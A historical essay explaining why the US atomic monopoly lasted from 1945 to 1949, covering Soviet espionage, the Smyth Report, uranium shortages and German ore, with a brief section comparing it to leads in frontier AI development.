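# Why the US atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and what that suggests about leads in AI

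## What the United States alone possessed from 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and six weeks. This monopoly began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the joint wartime bomb programme of the United States, Britain and Canada, tested a device in New Mexico under the code name Trinity. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first device, RDS-1, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans named that test Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, uses the same two dates for the monopoly.

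The US government said almost from the start that its atomic monopoly would end. In November 1945, President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers declared that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons, and Truman recalled that declaration when he announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September 1949 (Truman Library, 1949). But nobody knew how long the monopoly would last. Moscow's original plan of 1945 set the first test for 1947, about two years before it took place, according to Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the Sarov laboratory that built the first Soviet bomb, RDS-1. Burr, of the National Security Archive in Washington, estimates that American analysts expected the test one to four years later than it came. An explanation of the four-year gap therefore has to cover both what delayed the Soviet programme and what sped it up.

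### The steps to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The early bomb builders used two substances, both known as fissile material: uranium-235, which makes up only 0.71 per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Most of the work in a first bomb programme goes into getting enough of one or the other.

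Making an atomic bomb starts with finding, mining and concentrating uranium ore. A country can then take one of two routes. It can separate the uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, which is hard because the two forms are chemically the same and differ only slightly in weight. Or it can refine the natural uranium into very pure metal and load it into a large production reactor, which turns part of it into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, a chemical plant can extract it from the irradiated metal. A metalworking plant can then purify and shape it. On either route, the country also needs a working bomb design and an aircraft that can carry the bomb to a target.

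The Manhattan Project pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time, producing the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb that it dropped on Nagasaki. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet work, decided in 1943 to concentrate on plutonium after learning of the first American reactor. Chernyshev calls this an extremely risky decision. It made the date of RDS-1, the first Soviet bomb, depend on the reactor and on the chemical and metal plants that handled its output, because the first Soviet plant for separating uranium didn't deliver any enriched product until November 1949, some two months after the test.

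These steps involve knowledge, materials and industry. The physics of fission, the theory of reactors, the chemistry of plutonium and the design of the bomb are knowledge, which can cross a border in a journal or a briefcase. Uranium ore, pure uranium metal and the very pure graphite that reactors of this type require are materials, and a programme needs tons of them. The mines, refineries, reactors, chemical plants and bombers are industry, which takes workers and years to build. The division is a little rough, since some knowledge, such as how to make pure uranium metal, comes mostly from working in a factory.

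Chernyshev puts the jump in scale from laboratory plutonium to the Soviet plutonium factory at a factor of ten billion. In December 1947, more than two years into the all-out effort, a Soviet laboratory gave Kurchatov a solution containing micrograms of plutonium. The first Soviet experimental reactor, F-1, used nearly fifty tons of uranium and 450 tons of graphite (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*), and it supplied plutonium only for research. The production reactor that followed took 150 tons of uranium and more than 1,000 tons of graphite.

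Americans at the time disagreed about the main obstacle to building a bomb. In Gordin's account, physicists tended to think the secret was the physics, which was not especially difficult. Engineers such as General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it was the plants and the logistics. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) argues that there was no single secret. The Americans could hide the specifications, composition and inner workings of their bombs, but any government with enough determination and resources could eventually build one. Gordin sides with Groves, arguing that the shortage of uranium, the ruined heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy delayed the Soviet Union more than the physics did.

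### From the discovery of fission to Truman's announcement

Both countries started from the same public discovery. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in 1938, and throughout 1939 leading Soviet physicists tried to reproduce the experiment and calculate when a chain reaction would occur. In 1940 two of Kurchatov's students, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, found that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Nearly all the work stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941, as the physicists went to the front or to more urgent tasks. Kurchatov spent the following months protecting warships from magnetic mines.

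The Soviet Union restarted its uranium research early and on a very small scale. On 28 September 1942, nine weeks before the first American chain reaction, the State Committee of Defence (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume the research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order also called for a special nuclear laboratory and some small devices to separate uranium-235. The Council of People's Commissars' February 1943 progress report, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), lists the laboratory as set up in Kazan under Kurchatov, but one of the separation devices, due on 1 January, existed only as a draft.

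The laboratory moved to Moscow and in April 1943 became Laboratory No. 2, the centre of Soviet atomic research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the whole wartime programme had about twenty physicists. Laboratory No. 2 had a staff of 100 in 1944, including support workers. In September 1944, the month the first American production reactor started up, Kurchatov complained in a letter to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, that the work remained "completely unsatisfactory", above all in raw materials and separation.

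| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | August: Albert Einstein writes to President Roosevelt about uranium | Physicists repeat the Berlin experiment |
| 1940–41 | Government-funded research grows | July 1940: the Academy of Sciences forms a uranium commission. June 1941: the German invasion halts most work |
| 1942 | The Army takes over the bomb programme. 2 December: first chain reaction, in Chicago | 28 September: order to resume uranium research |
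| 1943 | The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos opens | 12 April: founding of Laboratory No. 2 |
| 1944 | September: first production reactor | 3 December: Beria takes charge of uranium work |
| 1945 | 16 July: Trinity test. 6 and 9 August: Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 20 August: Special Committee under Beria. 30 August: First Chief Directorate, the agency that runs the atomic industry |
| 1946 | Stockpile of 9 bombs | 25 December: first chain reaction, in the F-1 reactor in Moscow |
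| 1948 | Stockpile of 50 bombs | June: the production reactor reaches full power. 22 December: the chemical plant opens |
| 1949 | 23 September: Truman announces the Soviet explosion | February: the metal plant opens. 29 August: RDS-1 test |

Most of the Soviet dates come from Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the Kurchatov Institute, the successor of Laboratory No. 2. They are more reliable on their own institute's history than on the Manhattan Project, which they say started in the summer of 1940, two years too early. The production reactor may have run poorly at first, since the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it worked satisfactorily only from the autumn of 1948.

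Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, count six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the first American bombs, and another four to the Soviet test. The Soviet crash programme took up nearly all of that second interval. Stalin's government created the Special Committee two weeks after Hiroshima, and the test followed four years and nine days later. Gordin gives the Americans three and a half years for the same job, and adds that no country since has built a bomb faster. The Soviet Union took about half a year longer, having just lost 27 million people, though this somewhat understates the Soviet time because Kurchatov's laboratory already had two years of study behind it in August 1945. The monopoly lasted four years largely because the Soviet Union began in earnest only when the Americans had finished. This still doesn't explain why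 the job took four years, when Moscow had planned on two and Groves's estimates ran to ten or twenty.

### Four finishing lines

Gordin's main complaint about the forecasts of the 1940s is that people who said "five years" seldom specified whether they meant five years until a working reactor, a first explosion, a sizable stockpile, or a force able to strike the American heartland. The length of the monopoly also depends on which of these milestones marks its end.

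The United States achieved its first chain reaction on 2 December 1942 and the Soviet Union on 25 December 1946, an American lead of four years and three weeks, about the same as at the first test. From chain reaction to test, the United States needed a little over 31 months and the Soviet Union 32, so the two countries built their plants and made their first plutonium at about the same pace. The comparison is inexact, because Kurchatov had begun to design the production reactor in 1945, well before the first Soviet chain reaction, and the Americans were building separation plants for uranium-235 at the same time. Even so, the similarity weighs against the idea that stolen designs let the Soviet Union race through the final stages. If outside help saved time there, it mostly made up for handicaps that the Americans did not have.

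A first test shows that a design works and that a country has made enough fissile material for one device, but not that it has a weapon in service. The Soviet Union exploded RDS-1 on a 37.5-metre steel tower and did not test again until 24 September 1951, more than two years later. The White House announced that second explosion on 3 October (Truman Library, 1951).

Building a stockpile takes longer than testing a first bomb, and for much of the monopoly the American stockpile was tiny. The Department of Energy (1993) gives 2 bombs for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. (Chernyshev gives higher figures, ending at 235, but the Department's are the official ones.) The Soviet government ordered an assembly plant for 20 bombs a year in March 1949, before it knew whether the design would work, and had five bombs by March 1950. The plutonium figures show the gap better.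 By the end of 1949 American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms, by Chernyshev's count, and the Soviet Union possessed 19. Even after its first test, the Soviet Union was behind by a factor of fifty in the material that determines how many bombs a country can build.

The widest gap was in usable force, meaning bombs and the means to deliver them. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after Trinity. Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* describes the first American delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb, which was enough against Japan in 1945. Soviet airmen first dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, and the long-range air force received its first mass-produced model in 1953. Targets in Europe were presumably within reach by then, but Chernyshev writes that in the mid-1950s the Soviet Union still had no delivery vehicles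 that could reach American territory. If the American lead is counted until the Soviet Union could strike the United States, it lasted closer to ten years than to four.

### The monopoly as a precedent for AI

Writers on artificial intelligence now often cite these four years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes experts and officials who regularly turn to the brief American monopoly for lessons about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) opens with the years 1945 to 1949 to argue against a race. According to The National Interest (2025), the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has drawn explicit parallels between the Manhattan Project and AI. All of them are concerned with the lead, the time between one party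 reaching a capability and a rival reaching the same one. In AI the capability usually belongs to a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it essential in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* goes further and predicts that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate whoever lacks it. A China specialist writing for the Lowy Institute doubts that an American monopoly would last long enough for that, because Chinese developers are behind, though not by years. Theft also works differently in AI, because anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model if they have enough chips, whereas the bomb designs that Soviet spies obtained were of no use until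 there was plutonium.

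## What Soviet scientists learned from spies and from publications

Before the end of 1944, Soviet spies sent home little about how to build an atomic bomb, because the Americans were still working it out. Until then they reported mostly on whether a bomb was possible and on how to make fissile material for one. Those reports reached Moscow early, but the Soviet government was slow to use them.

In the autumn of 1940, Moscow told its intelligence officers to find out about British and American work on atomic weapons. *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* ("The role of espionage in creating the first Soviet nuclear weapons"; Zhang, 2023) reconstructs the story from documents that Russian archives have published since the 1990s. At first there was little worth stealing, because British and American physicists still published their results and Soviet physicists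 were doing work of similar quality.

One important publication was a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. He wondered whether to publish it, but did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, traces two secret calculations to that paper. Peierls and a fellow refugee, Otto Frisch, used it in 1940 to show the British government that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, who later led the design of RDS-1, used it to reach much the same answer, but Germany invaded before they could publish.

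### The British report and the lost year

The British government asked six physicists, the MAUD committee, to check Peierls and Frisch's claims. In July 1941 they reported that Britain could build a uranium bomb in two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy since the mid-1930s, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the cabinet member whose committee supervised the atomic work. Cairncross saw every report that came to Hankey's office, according to John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage (*John Earl Haynes's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017). Cairncross passed the MAUD report to Anatoly Gorsky, the head of Soviet intelligence at the London embassy, who sent it to Moscow in October 1941.

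President Roosevelt heard the same findings in the same month from his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, and told him to go ahead. Beria, whose security police ran the foreign spies, did nothing. Holloway's explanation is that the German army was driving towards Moscow, and that Beria thought the material from Cairncross and his friends was too good and might be a trap. Zhang's explanation is that Beria feared a quarrel with Britain, and so refused an official's proposal to have a panel of physicists look at the reports.

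For a year the reports stayed inside the two intelligence services, the army's GRU and the foreign branch of the security police, which kept changing its name and which Haynes calls the KGB. Starting in May 1942, the GRU wrote to the Academy of Sciences to ask whether the foreign research had any merit. The Academy replied that it had no information about nuclear physics abroad and thought a military use during the war unlikely. By then the KGB had had the British report for seven months. Beria drafted a summary for Stalin in March 1942 but didn't send it until 6 October, eight days after Stalin had signed the order to resume uranium research.

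Concern about Germany helped prompt that order. In the spring of 1942 Sergei Kaftanov, the State Committee of Defence's representative for science, obtained a captured German officer's notebook containing calculations for an atomic bomb, and he told Stalin. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports on Britain and the United States with arousing the Kremlin's interest in its nuclear physicists. The reports did eventually have that effect, but only after a year and with the added fear of a German bomb.

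### Kurchatov's verdicts

On 27 November 1942 Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the State Committee of Defence, called Igor Kurchatov to Moscow and gave him the intelligence files, which no nuclear physicist had assessed before. Kurchatov wrote his first assessment the same day, concluding that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and the United States in every aspect of uranium research and should bring its best scientists into the work. According to Holloway, Kurchatov thought that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had believed, and that very good physicists had clearly written the British report. From then on, Kurchatov regularly assessed what the spies collected and gave them lists of what he wanted to know next.

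Kurchatov rated the reports on isotope separation, the process of separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, as the most valuable. Soviet physicists had put their early effort into centrifuges and believed the rival method, diffusion through a membrane, was practically useless for heavy elements. The British had chosen diffusion. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) quotes a 14-page memorandum in which Kurchatov admitted that the British choice "was unexpected by our physicists and chemists". By the summer of 1943 he was calling diffusion the most promising method for making uranium-235 in quantity.

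Avoiding this dead end did not make RDS-1 any earlier, because the Soviet diffusion plant delivered no enriched uranium until after the test. Separation was therefore not on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when a project finishes. Haynes argues that the Soviet Union got its bomb in a fraction of the time because it could skip the dead ends that the Manhattan Project had pursued. It did skip many of them, but its crash programme still took about half a year longer than the American one.

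The reports on plutonium had more effect on the date of the first Soviet bomb. They began to arrive at the end of 1942. In March 1943 Kurchatov explained to Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister in charge of the uranium work, how the new element forms. The following month the KGB collected more material at his request, and he checked the figures with his own calculations. By July the British and American material had convinced him that plutonium could serve as the explosive in a bomb. Until then, Zhang writes, Soviet physicists had regarded uranium-238, which makes up over 99 per cent of natural uranium, as useless. Now they could turn it into plutonium, so they could build a bomb without first learning to separate uranium isotopes. Kurchatov's choice of plutonium was all the riskier because no Soviet laboratory had any, and for almost five years he had to rely on other people's measurements and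 his own calculations.

The reactor plans changed in the same months, and here the stolen material directly affected the date of RDS-1. Before the war, Soviet physicists had settled on a reactor that used enriched uranium and ordinary water, so the whole project would have had to wait for a separation plant. Kurchatov learned from the spies that the British and Americans were working on natural-uranium reactors with graphite or heavy water, and that a graphite reactor in Chicago had already run. In a report of 30 July 1943, he wrote that the foreign results had revolutionised the Soviet project, and he moved these two types to the top of the list. A year later, the GRU delivered drawings, test records and operating instructions from the Chicago reactor.

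Kurchatov had reasons to praise the intelligence generously, since he was writing to the men who ran the spies and controlled his budget. His praise is still believable where it embarrassed his own side, as it did in the memorandum on separation and again in May 1944, when he wrote that the common Soviet opinion that the uranium problem had no technical solution was wrong. Zhang often infers influence from timing alone, crediting a report because Laboratory No. 2 took up its subject after it arrived. Kurchatov's own words support this inference for graphite reactors and diffusion, but for some smaller topics the only evidence is the sequence of dates.

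Kurchatov (1944) also used the intelligence to ask for more support, telling Beria in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* that foreign countries had gathered scientific and engineering power on a scale unprecedented in the history of science. Beria took over the uranium work nine weeks later, but it remained small. In May 1945, he and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff.

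### The spies at Los Alamos

The KGB had meanwhile failed for three years to recruit atomic scientists in the United States. It had the names of leading ones, some from Cairncross, but none of those it approached would help. The GRU did recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, but the FBI saw him meet a Soviet officer, and the Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. The Soviet services had their real successes in 1944, mostly through people who volunteered or whom the Army happened to send to the right place.

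| Spy | Position | What he passed, or could have passed | Period and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to Lord Hankey in London | The British finding that a bomb was feasible | 1941, through Gorsky at the embassy |
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | Uranium separation, the properties of plutonium, a description of the plutonium bomb | From 1941 in Britain; from February 1944 through the courier Harry Gold |
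| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Work on the plutonium bomb | From autumn 1944, at first through his college roommate |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Knowledge of one component, from making models of it | From late 1944, through his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy network, and Gold |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Possibly the bomb's electrical firing circuit | At Los Alamos 1944–46, through the lawyer Isidore Needleman |

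Klaus Fuchs was by far the most important of the spies. He was a German Communist who had fled from Hitler to Britain, joined the British atomic project, and was warning Moscow about the American one by the end of 1941. When the British sent him to New York two years later, the GRU handed him over to the KGB. The KGB made contact with him but lost touch for months when he moved to Los Alamos, because it did not know where he had gone and he did not know whom to contact there.

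Fuchs sent information from Los Alamos that Kurchatov could not get at home. Holloway singles out his data on plutonium, including a property that had given the American designers serious trouble and was entirely new to the Soviet side. Fuchs also described the bomb before anyone had tested it. He was valuable because of his rank, since scientific staff could attend meetings across the laboratory, while ordinary employees saw only what their own tasks required. Before he came to Los Alamos, he had helped design the control system of the American diffusion plant. Carr (2020), in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, adds that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the plutonium bomb because he had played a major part in developing it.

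Hall and Greenglass knew much less than Fuchs, but together the three solved a problem that had hampered the Soviet side since 1941, which was that a single source may exaggerate, misunderstand or work for the enemy. Haynes points out that Moscow had a senior theorist, a young physicist and a machinist who saw the same bomb from different positions. Beria was so suspicious that the agreement between their reports may have mattered to him almost as much as the content.

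The public did not know about Seborer until Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, reported finding him in a few dozen pages of declassified FBI files. In 1955 Needleman, a lawyer close to the American Communist Party, had written Seborer's name on a piece of paper for a comrade, added that he had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper. The comrade was an FBI informant. By then Seborer was living in Moscow. In January 2020 *The New York Times* suggested that he had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, uses the laboratory's records to reject this. Seborer was a low-ranking technician who would have understood the firing circuit and some measuring methods, but he had no access to the work on plutonium. Carr, the historian of the laboratory's own research archive, makes a strong case about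 what Seborer could have seen. What he passed on is still unknown. Much of what the GRU did is also unknown, because far fewer of its files have come out than the KGB's. Haynes notes that decoded Soviet cables still contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person. Former KGB officers wrote in the early 1990s about another source at Los Alamos, called Perseus, but Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not yet been publicly exposed.

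### What needed no spy

In the summer of 1945, several agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, six days before the actual test on 16 July. Stalin's government therefore knew that a bomb was nearly finished, and had a description of it, while its own project was still at the laboratory stage. At the Potsdam conference later that month, Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual force. Three Soviet officials present remembered Stalin saying afterwards that the Soviet project would have to speed up, but he made the project the state's first priority only after Hiroshima.

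The destruction of Hiroshima moved Stalin to order a crash programme, which nearly four years of secret reports had not done. Until the summer of 1945, the spies' reports on the bomb's power rested entirely on calculation. A cautious reader could suspect that the British and Americans had made a mistake or were planting false information, but not after Hiroshima. Holloway has found no sign that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he thinks the attack took Stalin by surprise. It is hard to separate the effect of Hiroshima from that of the war's end, which came the same month and freed the people and factories that a crash programme needed. But the war in Europe had been over since May, and the request made that month was for only 400 people, which suggests that the end of the war was not the whole explanation.

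The American government then published a good part of what Kurchatov had been collecting. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army released an official account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. The Smyth Report explained in general terms which methods of making uranium-235 and plutonium the Americans had tried and built plants for, but left out the design of the bomb. A Russian translation soon appeared. *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»* ("Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report"), a blog post by voiks, describes it as widely available in the Soviet Union, which is odd because Stalin's censors probably let few American works through.

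Kurchatov probably learned little from the Smyth Report, but he could share it openly, unlike his stolen papers. He was not free to tell his colleagues where his information came from, so many of them assumed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Thousands of engineers and managers who would never see an intelligence file could learn from the report how the parts of an atomic industry fitted together. Kurchatov could also check what his spies told him against this official American account.

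Other open sources helped a little. In September 1943 the project received a 1942 German physics journal with a series of articles on neutrons, a subject German physicists were still publishing on during the war. In April 1948 a story in *The New York Times* about an American reactor that would make more fuel than it burned led the Academy of Sciences to recommend studying the idea. But by then the British and Americans had kept their most useful results out of print for years, and when the Soviet project began in 1942, spies were its only source on British and American work.

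### Copying a bomb that worked

Khariton's group already had its own bomb design when the American sketches arrived in the summer of 1945. The physicists who saw the sketches argued over what to do, and some were reluctant to give up their own work. Khariton was 89 when Higgins interviewed him in the 1990s for *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. He recalled that the American tests and bombings settled the matter, because the stolen plan "had already been tested" and relations with the United States were getting worse. Khariton also told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

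Copying still took a lot of work. Khariton said the team had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, so "we had to repeat all the work done by the Americans" to be sure the sketches were not disinformation. The team feared this even though there were three sources at Los Alamos. The copy was probably not exact, because an exact copy would have cost more than one adapted to Soviet factories. From the sketches, Khariton knew what answer his calculations should reach. He estimated the gain at two or three years, though a design finished early would still have had to wait for its plutonium.

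He may have valued certainty more than speed. The Soviet Union would have very little plutonium for its first test, and a failure would have wasted it. The scientists might also have lost their freedom or their lives. They imagined that a second team, kept secret from them, was ready to replace them. In 1948, when spies sent details of several newer American bombs, Kurchatov praised the material but thought his own proposed design was more efficient. For the first test, the scientists still used the American design that had already worked. They tested their own design in 1951, and Khariton said it was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful.

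The best-known opponent of copying was Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the most eminent Soviet physicist, who had spent about twelve years at Cambridge and sat on Beria's Special Committee. In November 1945 he complained to Stalin that the project was repeating everything the Americans had tried, which was slow and expensive, instead of finding its own way. He also compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but cannot read the score, and added a postscript asking Stalin to show Beria the letter. He lost his seat on the committee and then, as his son told PBS, the directorship of his institute. Kapitsa wanted the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons more cheaply and did not object to the weapons themselves. Western admirers nevertheless long believed that he had refused to work on the bomb, a reputation that The New York Review of Books recalls in a review of his letters.

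Kapitsa's objection, which covered the whole American approach of trying every route at once as well as the bomb design, had some merit, because the Soviet Union did spend heavily on separation plants that contributed nothing to RDS-1. But arguments about expense did not persuade Stalin. Kurchatov's notes on a meeting of 25 January 1946 record Stalin asking what use Kapitsa's work was, and whether he and other leading physicists were working for the good of the country. Stalin told Kurchatov to build on a Russian scale and not to look for savings. Kapitsa was also proposing to look for a new method that might not exist, when a bomb of the American design had already destroyed Nagasaki.

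Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb later gave Kapitsa's argument some support. In 1948 Fuchs passed on a 1946 American concept for such a weapon, which nobody had tested. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem and gave the stolen material to only one of them. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953, came from an idea of Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the other group. Khariton told Higgins that the American information had been "all wrong", and that the spies had not realised it. The value of a stolen plan depends on how well its owner understands the problem, and the Americans had not shown that their 1946 concept worked, as they had with the atomic bomb in 1945.

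### The quarrel over credit

For four decades the Soviet authorities denied that spies had helped their scientists. When the files began to open around 1990, many of the physicists who had worked on the bomb learned for the first time how much of Kurchatov's apparent intuition was based on intelligence from London and New Mexico. Retired KGB officers claimed the credit for the bomb. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed both sides of the dispute in 1993. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), by an *Izvestia* journalist, presented unpublished material from the intelligence colonel Vladimir Barkovski. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, answered that physicists, not intelligence officers, had made the first Soviet bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) reports a lecture in which the same two men pointed to work Soviet physicists had done before 1941.

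A year later Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run Soviet spies in the 1940s, accused Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, three of the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, of passing on atomic secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) discussed the charges. The KGB's records are evidence against the charge about Oppenheimer. According to Haynes, KGB officers approached him from 1941 onwards without success, and the New York station finally told Moscow that he had become hostile. There was a related dispute about Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had also worked on the Manhattan Project. A 1945 report to Stalin contained Bohr's answers to a Soviet physicist's questions, with Kurchatov's evaluation of them. Russian intelligence conceded to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* that information might have come from such men,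 but denied that any of them had been agents.

In the same article, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, the deputy head of Russian foreign intelligence, admitted that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it, though his service had good reason to claim more credit. He said Soviet scientists had to be close to the answer before they could even assess what the spies sent. Khariton wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs, whose name he had first heard when the British arrested Fuchs in 1950. Khariton's anger was mostly about the hydrogen bomb, because he thought the intelligence officers were boasting about material that had been worthless.

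The two camps disagreed less about the first bomb than their quarrel suggested. Holloway and Zhang, using different sets of documents, both conclude that Soviet physicists could have built it without spies but would have needed longer. Spies could not supply the ore, however. In August 1945, the Soviet government had a description of the plutonium bomb but did not know where it would find the uranium to make one.

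## Seized uranium, new mines and German specialists

Uranium was the hardest of the Soviet project's shortages to fix in the spring of 1945. In May, Laboratory No. 2 had about seven tons of uranium oxide, containing roughly six tons of uranium, but its first experimental reactor, F-1, would need 46 tons of uranium. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) recounts that by August a Moscow factory had worked out how to make graphite pure enough for F-1. No Soviet mine, however, could supply the uranium the reactor needed. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) calls the shortage catastrophic.

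The Soviet government had known for years that it was short of uranium. It ordered uranium mining in November 1942, and in August 1943 it told two agencies to plan for at least 100 tons in 1944. Four months later Kurchatov wrote to Pervukhin, the minister in charge, that raw material was still the bottleneck. The target for 1944 had been cut to ten tons of uranium salts, which delayed the reactor indefinitely. These documents appear in *Уран для мира* ("Uranium for the World"), by Andreev, Andreev and Borodina (2014), a history of the Soviet mining company in East Germany by people connected with the company.

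The existing mines were tiny. In April 1945 the uranium mines of Soviet Central Asia had 565 workers, including builders, and donkeys and the occasional camel carried the ore down from the Pamir mountains. Moscow had also tried to buy uranium from the United States in 1943 through the wartime aid programme, and received ten kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds. General Groves allowed the sale because the Russians would have learned from a refusal that uranium mattered, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory.

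### The attempt to corner the world's ore

Groves was buying uranium on a very different scale. By the end of 1943 he controlled two of the three known sources, the Belgian Congo and Canada, according to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*. Germany held the third, Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. Groves then tried to control the world market in uranium ore through an Anglo-American body, described in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The trust's purchases were meant to supply the Manhattan Project and leave little for anyone else.

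In a secret letter of December 1945, Groves (1945), the Trust's chairman, reported that its member countries had 97 per cent of the output of countries *already producing* uranium. Gordin describes this figure more broadly, as the Trust's share of the world's known uranium. Groves also reported that of the large, poorer deposits that companies could soon mine at a profit, the British Empire had 60 per cent, in South Africa, and Sweden had the rest. Of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more if cost were no object, the Trust's countries had only 35 per cent, and the rest lay in Russia and Argentina.

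Groves knew that the Soviet Union had uranium ore. He told his superiors that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible, but he thought the Russians could not use their own deposits unless they ignored the cost entirely. Seven weeks later, Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for savings. A monopoly of good ore can make production too expensive for a commercial rival, but Stalin was willing to pay almost anything.

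The Trust also suffered because few people had looked for uranium. Before the war it was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so there was little reason to prospect for it, and most experts thought it was rare. Gordin notes that the post-war rush showed it to be reasonably plentiful. Groves thought geologists might find new deposits in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa. He did not mention Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, where Soviet geologists had started searching in September and which turned out to have the richest deposits in Europe.

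The Trust still hurt the Soviet project by keeping Congolese and Canadian ore out of Moscow's reach while Soviet mines could supply almost nothing. New mines would take years to reach full output, so in 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union needed uranium that others had already mined.

### The search in Germany

Germany was the most likely place to find uranium, since it had captured Belgian stocks of Congolese ore in 1940. On 23 March 1945, at a meeting in Stalin's office, Beria proposed sending teams to search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had created it. He chose his deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin, who had run prison mines in the Arctic, to take charge. On 11 April the head of state security passed on a report from a London source that in 1942 the Germans had moved the Belgian and French stocks to Silesia and other eastern regions.

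Two Soviet specialists reached Vienna on 13 April, soon after the Red Army took the city. They questioned Austrian physicists, collected about 340 kilograms of uranium metal, and learned the names of companies that might have made it, including Auer, the main German producer.

The Americans reached the biggest known uranium stock in Germany first. Andreev and colleagues cite a Soviet intelligence officer's report that Germany had stored about 1,200 tons of a Belgian uranium compound at Stassfurt and had later sent back 150 to 200 tons. Stassfurt lay in the future Soviet zone, but American troops captured it, and an American technical mission began removing the uranium on 15 April. If the officer's figures were right, the Americans removed about three times as much as the Soviet teams would find in all of Germany.

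Zavenyagin flew to Berlin on 3 May with a group of physicists, several of them in the uniforms of security police colonels. The group included Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, who worked on isotope separation. In all, close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany. Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff at the time, so Oleynikov reckons that work in Moscow almost stopped for two months.

On 4 May the group went to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics, the centre of the German uranium project. The Germans had moved most of the equipment south, but the papers were all there because the deputy director had never received the order to destroy them. The Soviet physicists learned little from the papers, and in some areas were already ahead of the Germans.

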